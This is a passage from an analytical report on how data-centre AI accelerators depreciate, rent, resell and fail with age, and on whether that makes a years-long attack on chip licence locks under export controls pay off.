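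### Why book value is a poor guide to an attacker's gain

Companies report the life of broad groups of equipment. Meta puts servers and network assets in a single class, which includes machines without accelerators. Servers and network equipment together make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, according to its filing (reproduced by edgar.tools, 2026), which has no separate line for accelerators. US accounting rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. Cooper considers this a more serious problem than the companies' estimates.

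When a company depreciates different kinds of equipment over a single period, it can hide how much sooner the accelerators wear out. Suppose it spends $60 million on accelerators that last four years and $40 million on other equipment that lasts eight. Depreciated separately, they cost $15 million and $5 million a year, or $20 million in total. Depreciating everything over five years also gives $20 million a year, so the yearly charge doesn't show that the accelerators last only four. After three years, the accelerators would have 25% of their value left, rather than the 40% implied by the five-year period.

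Outsiders have trouble finding even a company's total depreciation. Weil notes that none of the five companies lists it as a separate item on its income statement. A new US standard will require most companies to report it separately from 2028, along with other types of expense such as employee pay. But they won't have to separate the depreciation of accelerators from that of other equipment, such as network switches.

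A chip's age in the accounts can also understate how long attackers have had to study its design. A company starts depreciating a chip when it enters service, but attackers can start work as soon as the first chips of that design are available. A chip that enters service two years after its design was launched is new in the accounts, even though attackers may have been studying the design for two years. At the end of 2025, Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, on which it had not yet charged any depreciation.

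US rules don't require straight-line depreciation. They allow any systematic and rational method, and the National Law Review article suggests that an accelerated one may be more realistic for AI chips if their resale prices fall steeply at first. In the earlier example of a $50 million attack, suppose the chip still has a five-year life but the company switches from straight-line depreciation to the accelerated schedule, which deducts 40% of the remaining value each year. The chip's value after three years falls from $12,000 to about $6,480, and the break-even fleet doubles to about 9,120 chips.

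Companies must write down equipment that has lost too much value, but the test is lenient. Rajgopal explains that US rules require a write-down only if the total cash a company expects from using and finally selling the equipment, with no discount for the wait, is less than its book value. Suppose a chip has a book value of $15,000 and should bring in $5,500 a year for three more years. The total is $16,500, so the company writes nothing down. A buyer who wanted a 15% yearly return would pay only about $12,600 for the same income. Companies also usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable equipment can make up for chips that have lost most of their value.

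Rajgopal distinguishes book value from three other measures: what a chip will earn in its owner's business, what a buyer would pay for it, and what it would cost to buy the same computing power today (its replacement cost). An attacker's gain depends on these three and hardly at all on book value. A smuggler who plans to sell unlocked chips cares about the resale price. A company that plans to run the chips itself would look at what they earn, but would not spend more on an attack than it would cost to buy the same computing power legally. A state under export controls cares most about replacement cost, at the prices it would actually have to pay.

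### What each estimate would leave after three years

With these reservations, these chip lifetimes can be applied to the earlier example, in which a $30,000 chip loses value in a straight line and a break comes after three years, costs $50 million to develop and costs $1,000 per chip to roll out.

| Life of the chip | Who uses or supports this figure | Value left after three years | Chips needed to break even |
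|---|---|---|---|
| One to three years | Jarc (one to two), Burry (two to three) | Nothing | The attack never pays |
| Four years | Nebius, low end of Nvidia's range | $7,500 | About 7,690 |
| Five years | Amazon for some equipment, Lambda, SiliconANGLE's forecast | $12,000 | About 4,545 |
| 5.5 years | Meta | About $13,640 | About 3,960 |
| Six years | Alphabet, CoreWeave, high end of Nvidia's range | $15,000 | About 3,570 |

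A three-year attack is worthless only under Burry's and Jarc's estimates. The much-debated disagreement between Amazon and Meta changes the result very little. It matters much more whether chips last three years or four. An owner of 100,000 chips would recover the cost of the attack if the chips lasted three years and two months, while an owner of 10,000 would need them to last at least three years and nine months. If chips lasted three and a half years, Burry would be much closer to the truth than Nvidia, but the attack would still pay off for the larger owner.

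Even chips with a life of exactly three years may still be worth something at the end of it. Suppose a company buys accelerators for $30,000 each and plans to sell them for $12,000 each after three years. It would depreciate the other $18,000 at $6,000 a year, the same yearly charge as for a chip that it keeps for five years until it is worth nothing. Burry describes his two to three years as a replacement cycle, and another company can go on using a chip that the first one replaces. The zero in the table follows only if nobody has a use for the chip after that time, which is a much stronger claim than that hyperscalers should deduct its cost sooner.

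If the lock blocks only the training of large models, the relevant lifetime is how long a chip stays good enough for training. SiliconANGLE puts that at one to two years, so an attack that takes three years would come too late for a company competing against the newest hardware. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for frontier use is more than twice as long, at 4.7 to 5.9 years after launch. SiliconANGLE is describing what cloud companies will want to do once they have better chips, but an owner under export controls may be unable to buy those chips.

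## Market evidence: how rental and resale prices change with a chip's age

An attacker who unlocks an old chip can use it, rent it out or sell it, and market prices give some idea of what that is worth. Rents for the H100, Nvidia's main Hopper chip, fell steeply until late 2025, which supported the view that a slow attack comes too late. In 2026 they rose again, as did rents for the H100's 2020 predecessor, the A100. A chip's price can change because the chip has aged or because computing power has become scarcer. A regulator who counts on depreciation needs to know the effect of age alone, because today's shortage may be over by the time anyone breaks a lock on chips that aren't yet on sale.

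### When an old chip stops paying for itself

An owner who wants to make money keeps a chip running as long as its rent is higher than the cost of electricity, hosting and repairs. The purchase price doesn't matter at that point, because switching the chip off won't bring the money back. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of running AI models, gives a formula for a GPU's hourly cost. Without the term for depreciation, it becomes

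running cost per hour = kW × PUE × E + P × m / 8,760.

Here kW is the average power draw, E is the price of a kilowatt-hour, P is the purchase price, and m is the yearly maintenance cost as a share of P, which the paper sets at 3%. PUE is the data centre's total electricity use divided by what the computers use, typically 1.3 to 1.5, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

In September 2026, six years after the A100's launch, even the cheapest A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory rented for about three times their running cost. Prices ranged from $1.09 to $5.07 an hour, according to Thunder Compute (2026), a company that rents them out. Running an A100 costs about 35 cents an hour if space in a data centre costs 20 cents. Electricity accounts for another 11 cents, assuming a price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.4 and a draw of about 0.8 kilowatts at full load, including the chip's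 share of the server. Maintenance on a $12,000 chip adds 4 cents.

A chip's rent falls when a better one comes out, because customers pay for work done. Suppose a new chip does four times the work of an old one and rents for $6 an hour. A customer who can get either will pay at most $1.50 an hour for the old one. If the new chip's rent falls to $1.40, the old chip can earn no more than 35 cents an hour, and its owner may as well switch it off.

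Bitcoin mining shows how quickly hardware can lose its value. Mining machines had an estimated economic life of only 16 months because more power-efficient ones kept arriving, according to DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025), although the miners' accounts assumed five years. AI chips do more varied work than mining machines, which all do one calculation. They also have a much wider margin over their electricity bill at recent rents, while electricity takes up much of what mining machines earn.

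When newer chips are scarce, their price and performance no longer limit what older chips can rent for. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) per second on frontier workloads as Hopper chips did a year earlier. In spring 2026, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $4.95 an hour, according to the investor Tunguz. If the factor of 30 applied to all work and everyone could get a B200, no one would pay more than about 17 cents an hour for an H100, a Hopper chip. Yet H100s reached $2.94 an hour in late May, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). The price was higher partly because the factor of 30 includes a year of software improvements and doesn't apply to every task, and partly because customers couldn't get enough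 Blackwells.

### The fall in H100 rents up to 2025

The longest public series of H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index averages rental prices at large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces, gives the large clouds more weight, and includes survey data on contracts. The one-year contract prices cover the middle half of the range.

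| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
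| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the contract range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21% a year. The composite index fell faster, by about 34% a year from late 2023.

For large fleets, contract prices are a better guide than posted hourly prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most rental business by value takes place under private contracts, while posted hourly prices often stay fixed for months and adjust late. In the table, for example, the contract midpoint rose by about a third between January and March 2026, while the composite index hardly moved.

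Age explains only part of each decline. The H100 came onto the market during a shortage, so early rents were unusually high. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put the original rate at about $4.70 an hour. By October 2024, it was describing an oversupply, with H100s renting at close to cost. Part of the fall in rents therefore came from the shortage ending, and would have happened even if Nvidia had released no new chips.

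### The rise in 2026

Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although most observers had expected Hopper rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from image and video generation and from AI agents, which carry out long tasks and use far more computing power than chatbots. Supply was also tight. Memory prices had jumped, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres as a result. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, but it has a financial interest in the market because it sells the data and helps arrange rentals.

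*H100 prices are melting UP* acknowledges that the price decline Latent Space described in 2024 didn't last. It also cites a claim by Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, that H100s were worth more than they had been three years earlier. But the midpoint of his firm's contract prices was $2.40 in April 2026, still 21% below the early 2023 midpoint.

Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest claim on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* on 12 October. Feeley quotes him as saying that the value of even an H100 was "higher than it was last year" and that computing power was still constrained. His explanation is therefore scarcity rather than slower ageing. Feeley objects that scarcity rarely lasts, and that an H100 is worth far less in a glut.

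Figures from Ornn, a company that publishes GPU rental indices, also show rents rising. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in October that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a newer Hopper chip. A100 rents had also risen, and every model rented for 9% to 143% more than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) also reports rising rents, but it treats those last percentages as the increases since January, which would put the H100 at 54% and the A100 at 9%.

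The Russian article also describes a dip in the first quarter, when H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level while SemiAnalysis's contract prices were climbing. Someone judging the life of the H100 in March could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which index they used.

### CoreWeave's older chips

CoreWeave has rented out A100s and H100s long enough for some contracts to expire. In November 2025, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said a customer had immediately rented a batch of H100s from an expired contract at 95% of the original price. In August 2026, he announced an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A signed contract is better evidence than an advertised price, but Tom's Hardware doesn't give the price of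 this one, which could be low despite the contract's length.

Rents then rose further. CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The company said rents for its Ampere chips (the A100's generation) and Hopper chips rose 30% to 50% that quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

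CoreWeave has a large financial stake in old chips keeping their value. It owes about $47 billion, and its interest costs in the third quarter were four times its operating income. According to finanzen.at's *CoreWeave* (2026), the first contract on a batch of chips is supposed to pay off the debt on them, and renewals then bring in revenue with no new capital spending. CoreWeave's finance chief said in August that only a very limited share of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so the good results come from a small sample.

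Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, argues that CoreWeave earns only 2% to 3% a year before tax on its invested capital. A return that low would be a serious problem for shareholders, but it would matter much less to an attacker who already owns the chips.

### Old and new chips on the same date

Comparing chips of different ages on the same date removes much of the effect of a general shortage, because the shortage affects all of them. By this measure, the H100 continued to lose value relative to newer chips in 2026. According to Andreessen Horowitz's figures, its rent rose 35% between January and October, while the B200's rose 120%. The H100's rent therefore fell 39% relative to the B200's in less than ten months.

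Such comparisons are unstable, as the H200 shows. Tunguz reports that within six weeks in spring 2026, the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour, and its premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. The H200's rent thus went from 88% of the B200's to 64%. By October, however, the H200's rent had risen more since January than the B200's had.

The A100 and H100 are further apart in age. In China, where export controls restrict supply, an eight-chip A100 server in the Yangtze River Delta rented for an average of 39,000 yuan a month on 9 October 2026, according to *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). An H100 server in the same region averaged 82,500 yuan in September, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, so the A100 rented for 47% as much. In Thunder Compute's figures, the cheapest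 A100 rented for 38% as much as the cheapest H100.

When the H100 was new, its selling point was three times the A100's performance for twice the price, according to Latent Space. If the A100 cost half as much as the H100 and now rents for 38% to 47% as much, its rent relative to its purchase price is only 5% to 25% lower than the H100's, even though it is almost two and a half years older. That is a slow decline of about 2% to 11% for each extra year of age. The estimate is rough and uses asking prices from a very tight market, where customers who can't get the chip they want take an older one, which narrows the gap in rents.

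Even so, scarcity doesn't raise every chip's rental price. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, rented for 69,000 yuan per server in September, about 9% less than in August. SMM says it is the only Hopper model whose rental price has seen a sustained fall.

### Resale prices

Resale prices, which matter most to a smuggler, are less reliable than rents. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, collected asking prices for the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. New cards were listed at about $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while a commenter on Reddit said used cards sold for $2,000 to $4,000 on eBay. Relative to $11,000, the midpoint for new cards, the refurbished price is about 71% and the eBay price is 18% to 36%. Laurent warns that such figures don't establish a market-wide discount. The price gaps may reflect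 warranty and condition more than age.

At the upper end, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a September 2026 quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, or roughly $60,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server. SMM cautions that one quote doesn't represent the market. At the highest rent then on offer, 85,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, before paying for electricity or repairs. A buyer at that price would be counting on several more years of high rents from a design that first shipped in 2022.

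The V100, which Nvidia released almost ten years ago, has lost nearly all its resale value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter language model on V100s that cost about $60 each. Unlocking such chips would be pointless for a dealer, but an owner with cheap electricity and no better hardware could still do useful work with them.

### Research estimates of the yearly loss

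Economists measure falling computing hardware prices in two main ways. A matched-model index follows the price of the same product over time. A hedonic study relates the prices of many products to their measured performance to estimate how the price of a given level of performance changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2018 hedonic study of microprocessors, which found that the official matched-model index understated the price decline once sellers stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. Posted GPU rents could similarly understate a decline during a glut.

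Prices for Intel's processors fell 42% a year from 2004 to 2013, according to research by Byrne and colleagues cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). For AI hardware, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumes that a chip's value falls as fast as new GPUs improve in performance per dollar. That rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, with a 90% confidence interval of about 21% to 34%. The paper also tests an extreme case of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, in which a chip loses half its value every year and has about 13% left after three.

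Neither figure measures what used accelerators sell for. A chip loses value at the rate new chips improve only if buyers can get as many new chips as they want and care only about performance per dollar. In a shortage, it loses value more slowly. If electricity or space is the main constraint, it may lose value faster, because a newer chip does more with the same power or space.

### The share of value left when a break is ready

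Falling rents have to be converted into value with some care. A chip's value is the total of its future rents minus its running costs, so it falls faster than the rent itself. Take an H100 that earns $3.05 an hour at first and costs 40 cents to run. If the rent falls 21% a year, it drops below the running cost after about eight and a half years. After three years, the rent is still 49% of its original level, but only 31% of the chip's lifetime profit remains. (This ignores interest and idle time.)

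The table applies this method to both H100 series and compares the results with the research estimates. The last column uses the earlier example of a $30,000 chip and a $50 million attack that takes three years.

| Basis for the decline | Yearly fall | Value left after 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar | 28% | 52% | 38% | 28% | 20% | About 4,800 |
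| Intel processor prices, 2004–2013 | 42% | 34% | 20% | 11% | 7% | About 10,300 |
| H100 one-year contracts to October 2025 | 21% in rent | 48% | 31% | 19% | 11% | About 6,000 |
| H100 composite index to October 2025 | 34% in rent | 33% | 17% | 8% | 3% | About 12,000 |

Even before the 2026 price rise, the market evidence suggested that a three-year attack could still make money, though less than under five-year straight-line depreciation, where 4,545 chips were enough to break even. On the fastest of the H100 price declines, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose money, but an owner of 100,000 would still make more than $360 million. After two more years of delay on the same decline, a chip would be worth less than the $1,000 it costs to convert.

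### A shortage or a longer life

How much the 2026 prices help an attacker depends on how long they last. At the contract series' 21% yearly decline, a three-year-old H100 would rent for about $1.50 an hour. Suppose a shortage has raised the rent to $2.40 when the break is ready. If the rent stays there for one year and then returns to its old path, the share of the chip's value left at the time of the break rises from 31% to 45%. If the shortage lasts two years, the share is 62%. If the increase is permanent and the rent falls 21% a year from the new level, the share is 70%.

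The break-even fleet falls from 6,000 chips to about 4,000, 2,800 and 2,500 respectively. A two-year shortage is worth almost as much to the attacker as a permanent change, because an ageing chip earns most of its remaining profit soon. But a shortage doesn't help an attacker who finishes the break after it ends, and one who needs a year to convert the fleet would miss about half of a one-year shortage.

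Strongly protected licence locks are not yet in use, so a slow attacker is unlikely to benefit from 2026 prices. But the price rise shows that chips can regain value after three years, which no fixed depreciation schedule accounts for. A regulator can't control when this happens, and shortages tend to come when demand for AI computing is strongest, which may be when the regulator most needs the lock to hold.

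Long leases give some indication of how fast owners expect rents to fall. In October 2026, a provider in east China asked 84,000 yuan a month per server for a five-year lease on 128 H100 servers, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A one-year lease elsewhere in China was on offer at 87,000 yuan. The 3% discount implies an expected fall of less than 2% a year. If both sides expected rents to fall 21% a year, a fair five-year rate would be about 57,000 yuan. However, the provider had not yet closed the deal, and four- to five-year leases in August had cost 75,000 to 76,000 yuan, which implies a fall of about 7% a year when compared with the October one-year price.

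Futures prices would give a broader view of expected rents. The exchange operator ICE and Ornn plan to launch futures contracts on H100 and H200 rents, according to LeoDex. If contracts for later years traded well below current rents, that would suggest a temporary shortage.

New supply will test more directly whether older chips hold their value. SemiAnalysis lists the arrival of large clusters of Nvidia's GB300 systems among the things to watch, along with shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity and AI companies' revenue growth. The next generation, Vera Rubin, is also coming into service. CoreWeave (2026) reports that its first Rubin systems produced 4.8 times as many tokens as GB200 systems on one customer's workload. Older chips could lose value quickly if enough of these new ones reach the market. Analysts predicted the same for Hopper when Blackwell arrived, but demand grew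 faster than supply.

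## Operating fleets: failure, retirement and replacement of older accelerators

A chip that burns out before the break is ready is worth nothing to an attacker, whatever working chips of its age sell or rent for. Records from large fleets suggest that most chips last much longer than three years, and that owners often retire them while they still work. If most data-centre GPUs died within three years, as one widely repeated claim says, a slow attack would fail for purely physical reasons.

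### Interruptions and dead chips

Some of the worry about short-lived GPUs comes from counts of interruptions to training. In 2024, Meta published a record of 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. According to Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faults in the GPUs or the links between them caused 148 of these stops, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Shilov treats all 220 as failed chips, which gives a failure rate of about 9% a year.

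The true rate of permanent chip failure was probably much lower. When thousands of chips train one model, each depends on results from the others, so a fault in one can stop them all. The operators then restart the job from a saved copy of the model. They may have to replace the faulty chip, but often they only have to reset it.

Errors can far outnumber dead chips, as records from Delta, an AI cluster at the University of Illinois, show. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors on Delta's 848 A40 and A100 GPUs over 855 days from January 2022. This averages about 75 errors per GPU, but a single faulty GPU produced roughly 60% of the total. A reset or reboot clears most kinds of error, though it can take a while. When a control processor on one GPU stopped responding, the staff needed 23 hours to let other jobs finish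 and restart the machine.

Cui and colleagues think the staff probably replaced the GPUs with the most serious memory faults. Six GPUs had memory errors that the hardware could detect but not correct, and on four the built-in repair, which substitutes a spare row of memory, had failed. Together these are at most ten GPUs, or 1.2% of the fleet in two years and four months. Other faults may have led to more replacements. Delta's GPUs were also used fairly lightly, with the A100s busy about half the time and the A40s 40% of it, and none was old enough to provide much evidence about a chip's fifth or sixth year.

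### Six years of failures on Titan

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from 2012 to 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU lifetimes from Titan in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020).

Titan's operators had forecast one failure a day, but at first it had about one a week, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. At that rate, about 0.3% of the GPUs would fail each year. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the worst point, when Titan had been in service for three and a half years, it was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. A full year at that pace would have affected 23% of the fleet.

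ORNL's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, the laboratory's summary of the study, traces the failures to silver sulphide corrosion in a resistor on the circuit board, not to the GPU chips themselves. The boards were hard to repair, so staff replaced them whole, and had replaced 9,500 by July 2017. Nvidia no longer made the K20X and had not planned spare parts for so many failures. The laboratory therefore replaced only the boards that Nvidia's model predicted were most likely to fail, based on their age, position and exposure to heat.

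Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, examined the 19,319 GPUs that entered service before 2016. Of these, 4,220 had a recorded failure and 15,099 (78%) had none. The laboratory removed many boards that had not yet failed, so 78% is not the survival rate.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, corrects for this. Suppose 10 of 100 boards fail in the first year, and the operator then removes 40 healthy ones. If 10 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year, 80 of the original 100 have no failure on record, but survival analysis estimates the chance of surviving both years at 90% × 80%, or 72%.

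In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads figures for Titan's GPUs from the Oak Ridge team's survival curves. More than 95% of the best-cooled third survived three years. After six years, survival in that third was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest. GPUs higher in the cabinets, where the cooling air arrived already warm, did worse.

These rates could be too high, because the laboratory removed some boards early that it expected to fail, although Goedecke notes that the study tries to allow for this. They could also understate physical life. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the Titan data, points out that a GPU could fail several times and counts only the first failure, so some GPUs counted as failures went back to work.

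Titan also shows that a good record from a young fleet can be misleading. Its GPUs looked unusually reliable for more than two years before the corrosion appeared. A similar hidden defect in a modern accelerator could ruin many of an attacker's chips while the attack was still in development, but a regulator cannot count on one.

Ageing chips also become less useful for large jobs while they can still run small ones. Zimmer and colleagues calculate that a job on 4,000 of Titan's older GPUs would run for an average of 11 hours between failures, compared with 57 hours on 4,000 of the replacements. The difference would hardly affect a job on a single GPU. The laboratory changed its scheduling so that large jobs were more likely to get the newer GPUs. An attacker with a mixed fleet could similarly train on the newest unlocked chips and use the oldest to run finished models.

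### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

The claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years comes from a post on X by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor. The post quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who says GPUs used steadily at 60% to 70% of capacity will last one or two years, or three at most. Shilov, who reported the claim in 2024, could not verify the architect's identity, but he found the claim plausible because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more.

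Goedecke suspects that the quotation comes from a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Such a service rewards people for sounding confident, and he thinks an architect who knew Google's failure rates would have given them. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim and adds that even lightly used data-centre GPUs last five years at most.

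Meta's record allows a rough test of GPU failure rates. If only 5% of GPUs survived three years and the risk of failure were constant, about 14% would fail in any 54 days. Meta would then have lost about 2,250 of its H100s during the 54 days it described. GPU and memory faults caused 220 interruptions in that period, so even if each one destroyed a chip, these faults cost Meta only about a tenth that many.

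The risk of failure could start low and rise steeply with age, so Meta's fairly new cluster is not enough evidence on its own. Most of Titan's GPUs still worked after three years, but they belonged to a much earlier generation, and newer GPUs draw more power. Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, is a closer comparison. It ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. Engelmann, who co-wrote the Titan study, has also examined Summit's memory errors with colleagues and describes uncorrectable errors as rare, though each one ends the job.

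Statements from the cloud companies also suggest longer chip lives. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still in full use, according to BGR. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020, so some of these servers could have been more than five years old. Neither statement gives the number of chips that failed, and Goedecke acknowledges that AWS may have been replacing dead A100s from a stock of unused ones. But both statements are on the record from named executives, unlike the architect's estimate.

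Failures on this scale change the attacker's calculation only slightly. In the five-year example, where a three-year attack costs $50 million, the break-even fleet is 4,545 chips if none fail. If 5% have failed by the end of the attack, the owner must have started with about 4,800. At Shilov's 9% a year, which is probably too high, a quarter would have failed and the owner would need to have started with about 6,000. An owner of 100,000 chips has far more than either number.

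### Why owners remove chips that still work

Titan was still working when its laboratory shut it down. Shortly before that, in June 2019, it was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). But the newer Summit was more than eight times as fast on the standard test. Goedecke thinks Titan could have kept running, but that the laboratory got more from spending its money and staff time on Summit.

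A limited power supply can force the same choice on a cloud company. Goedecke cites figures suggesting that a B100, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. A data centre with no spare power could therefore do two and a half times as much work by replacing its A100s with B100s, which could justify the switch even if each A100 still earned a profit. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that once newer chips do enough additional work per watt, the older chip becomes uneconomical to run and its remaining value approaches zero.

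However, a chip that still covers its running cost but takes up power a better chip could use is worthless only to an owner who is short of power and can get the better chip. Someone with spare electricity can still make money with it, as the A100's rents in 2026 show. These chips become available to such buyers when cloud companies retire them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many old accelerators a company still runs. Shivaram Rajgopal, the accounting writer, tried to work this out for Meta by reconstructing its fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta because it has said more about its chip counts than its rivals have, and because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its numbers easier to interpret. The reconstruction relies on assumptions, which he put in a public spreadsheet so that others could check or change them.

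Fast growth makes any such reconstruction a weak test of how long chips stay in service. Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips in one year and doubles its purchases in each of the next three. After four years, it owns 1.5 million chips if it has kept them all and 1.4 million if it has scrapped the first year's. A small error in the estimated purchases could hide the difference. An outsider would need the company to report its chips by age to learn when they leave service.

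Even a complete record of retirements would leave the chips' value uncertain. Rajgopal argues that replacing chips quickly doesn't prove that the old ones have lost their value. A company should decide whether to keep or replace a chip based on what it earns inside the business, but that depends on forecasts that outsiders can't see. He also notes that a new chip can't always take an old one's place, because it may need a different building, more power or better cooling. Old chips may therefore stay in old buildings longer than a performance comparison with new chips would suggest.

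### How quickly old chips stop mattering at the frontier

A chip that is still profitable for everyday work may no longer be much use for building the most capable models. Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for this, counted from the launch of the next generation, a range that reflects how fast the total in Epoch AI's data has been growing. The old chips stay in service and run as fast as before, but they make up a shrinking share of that total.

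If the total doubles every D months, a fixed stock of chips has, after t months, a share equal to

2^(−t/D)

of what it started with. Assume that D is ten months. After three years, the total has doubled 3.6 times, and the stock's share is 2^(−3.6), or about 8%, of its starting level. A stock that made up half of the world's computing power would then make up about 4%. At the same pace, a fixed stock falls to 11% of its starting share after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. In reality, an old generation usually goes on selling for a while after the new one launches, so its share falls more slowly at first.

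The result depends heavily on how fast the total grows. If it doubled every 20 months instead, a fixed stock would take six years to fall to 8%, and Petrie and Aarne's range would lengthen to 5.4 to 7.8 years. With two years between launches, breaking the old design four years after its launch would then leave 3.4 to 5.8 years of frontier use, instead of eight months to almost two years. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the recent growth can continue past 2030, because AI computing would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. They also expect that some AI development after 2030 may run on hardware installed between 2025 and 2030. Chips from those years could therefore stay useful the longest.

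A shrinking share matters most if the regulator is concerned about relative power, such as one state catching up with another. Some rules use an absolute threshold instead. O'Gara and colleagues mention a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and Meta's cluster achieved about 38% of its maximum. At that rate, 16,384 H100s would need about six months to reach the threshold. If the chips still worked in 2030, they would take just as long, however small their share of the world's computing power.

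### Owners who can't buy newer chips

The frontier displacement figures describe the whole market, in which somebody is always installing the newest chips. An owner who cannot buy those chips because of export controls adds capacity more slowly, so old chips remain a large part of its stock. The table applies the same formula to a single owner and shows the share of its computing power that comes from chips installed some years earlier, assuming those chips were its whole stock at the time and none has failed.

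| How fast the owner's computing power grows | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months | 19% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Doubles every 20 months | 44% | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| Doubles every 3 years | 63% | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| Doesn't grow | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A break that arrives after four years would unlock 4% of the computing power of an owner whose capacity doubles every ten months. Such an owner might not bother to use it. The same break would unlock 40% for an owner whose capacity doubles every three years, and all of it for an owner who cannot add capacity.

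China is the main example of a restricted market. Fortune (2025) quotes analysts who call its demand for AI chips "insatiable" and say its supply is several generations behind that of the United States and several times smaller. They expect the black market to keep filling the gap, even though Beijing has banned some American chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have been diverted to countries under export controls.

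Older Nvidia chips are still in commercial use in China. In October 2026, A100 servers had monthly rental prices and a five-year H100 lease was on offer. These chips have no licence lock, so operators didn't have to break one to use them. But the rents and the long lease suggest that Chinese operators would still have a use for unlocked accelerators well after a three-year attack. How much longer depends partly on Chinese chipmakers. If they supply enough good accelerators, the old Nvidia chips will lose value in China too, regardless of export controls.

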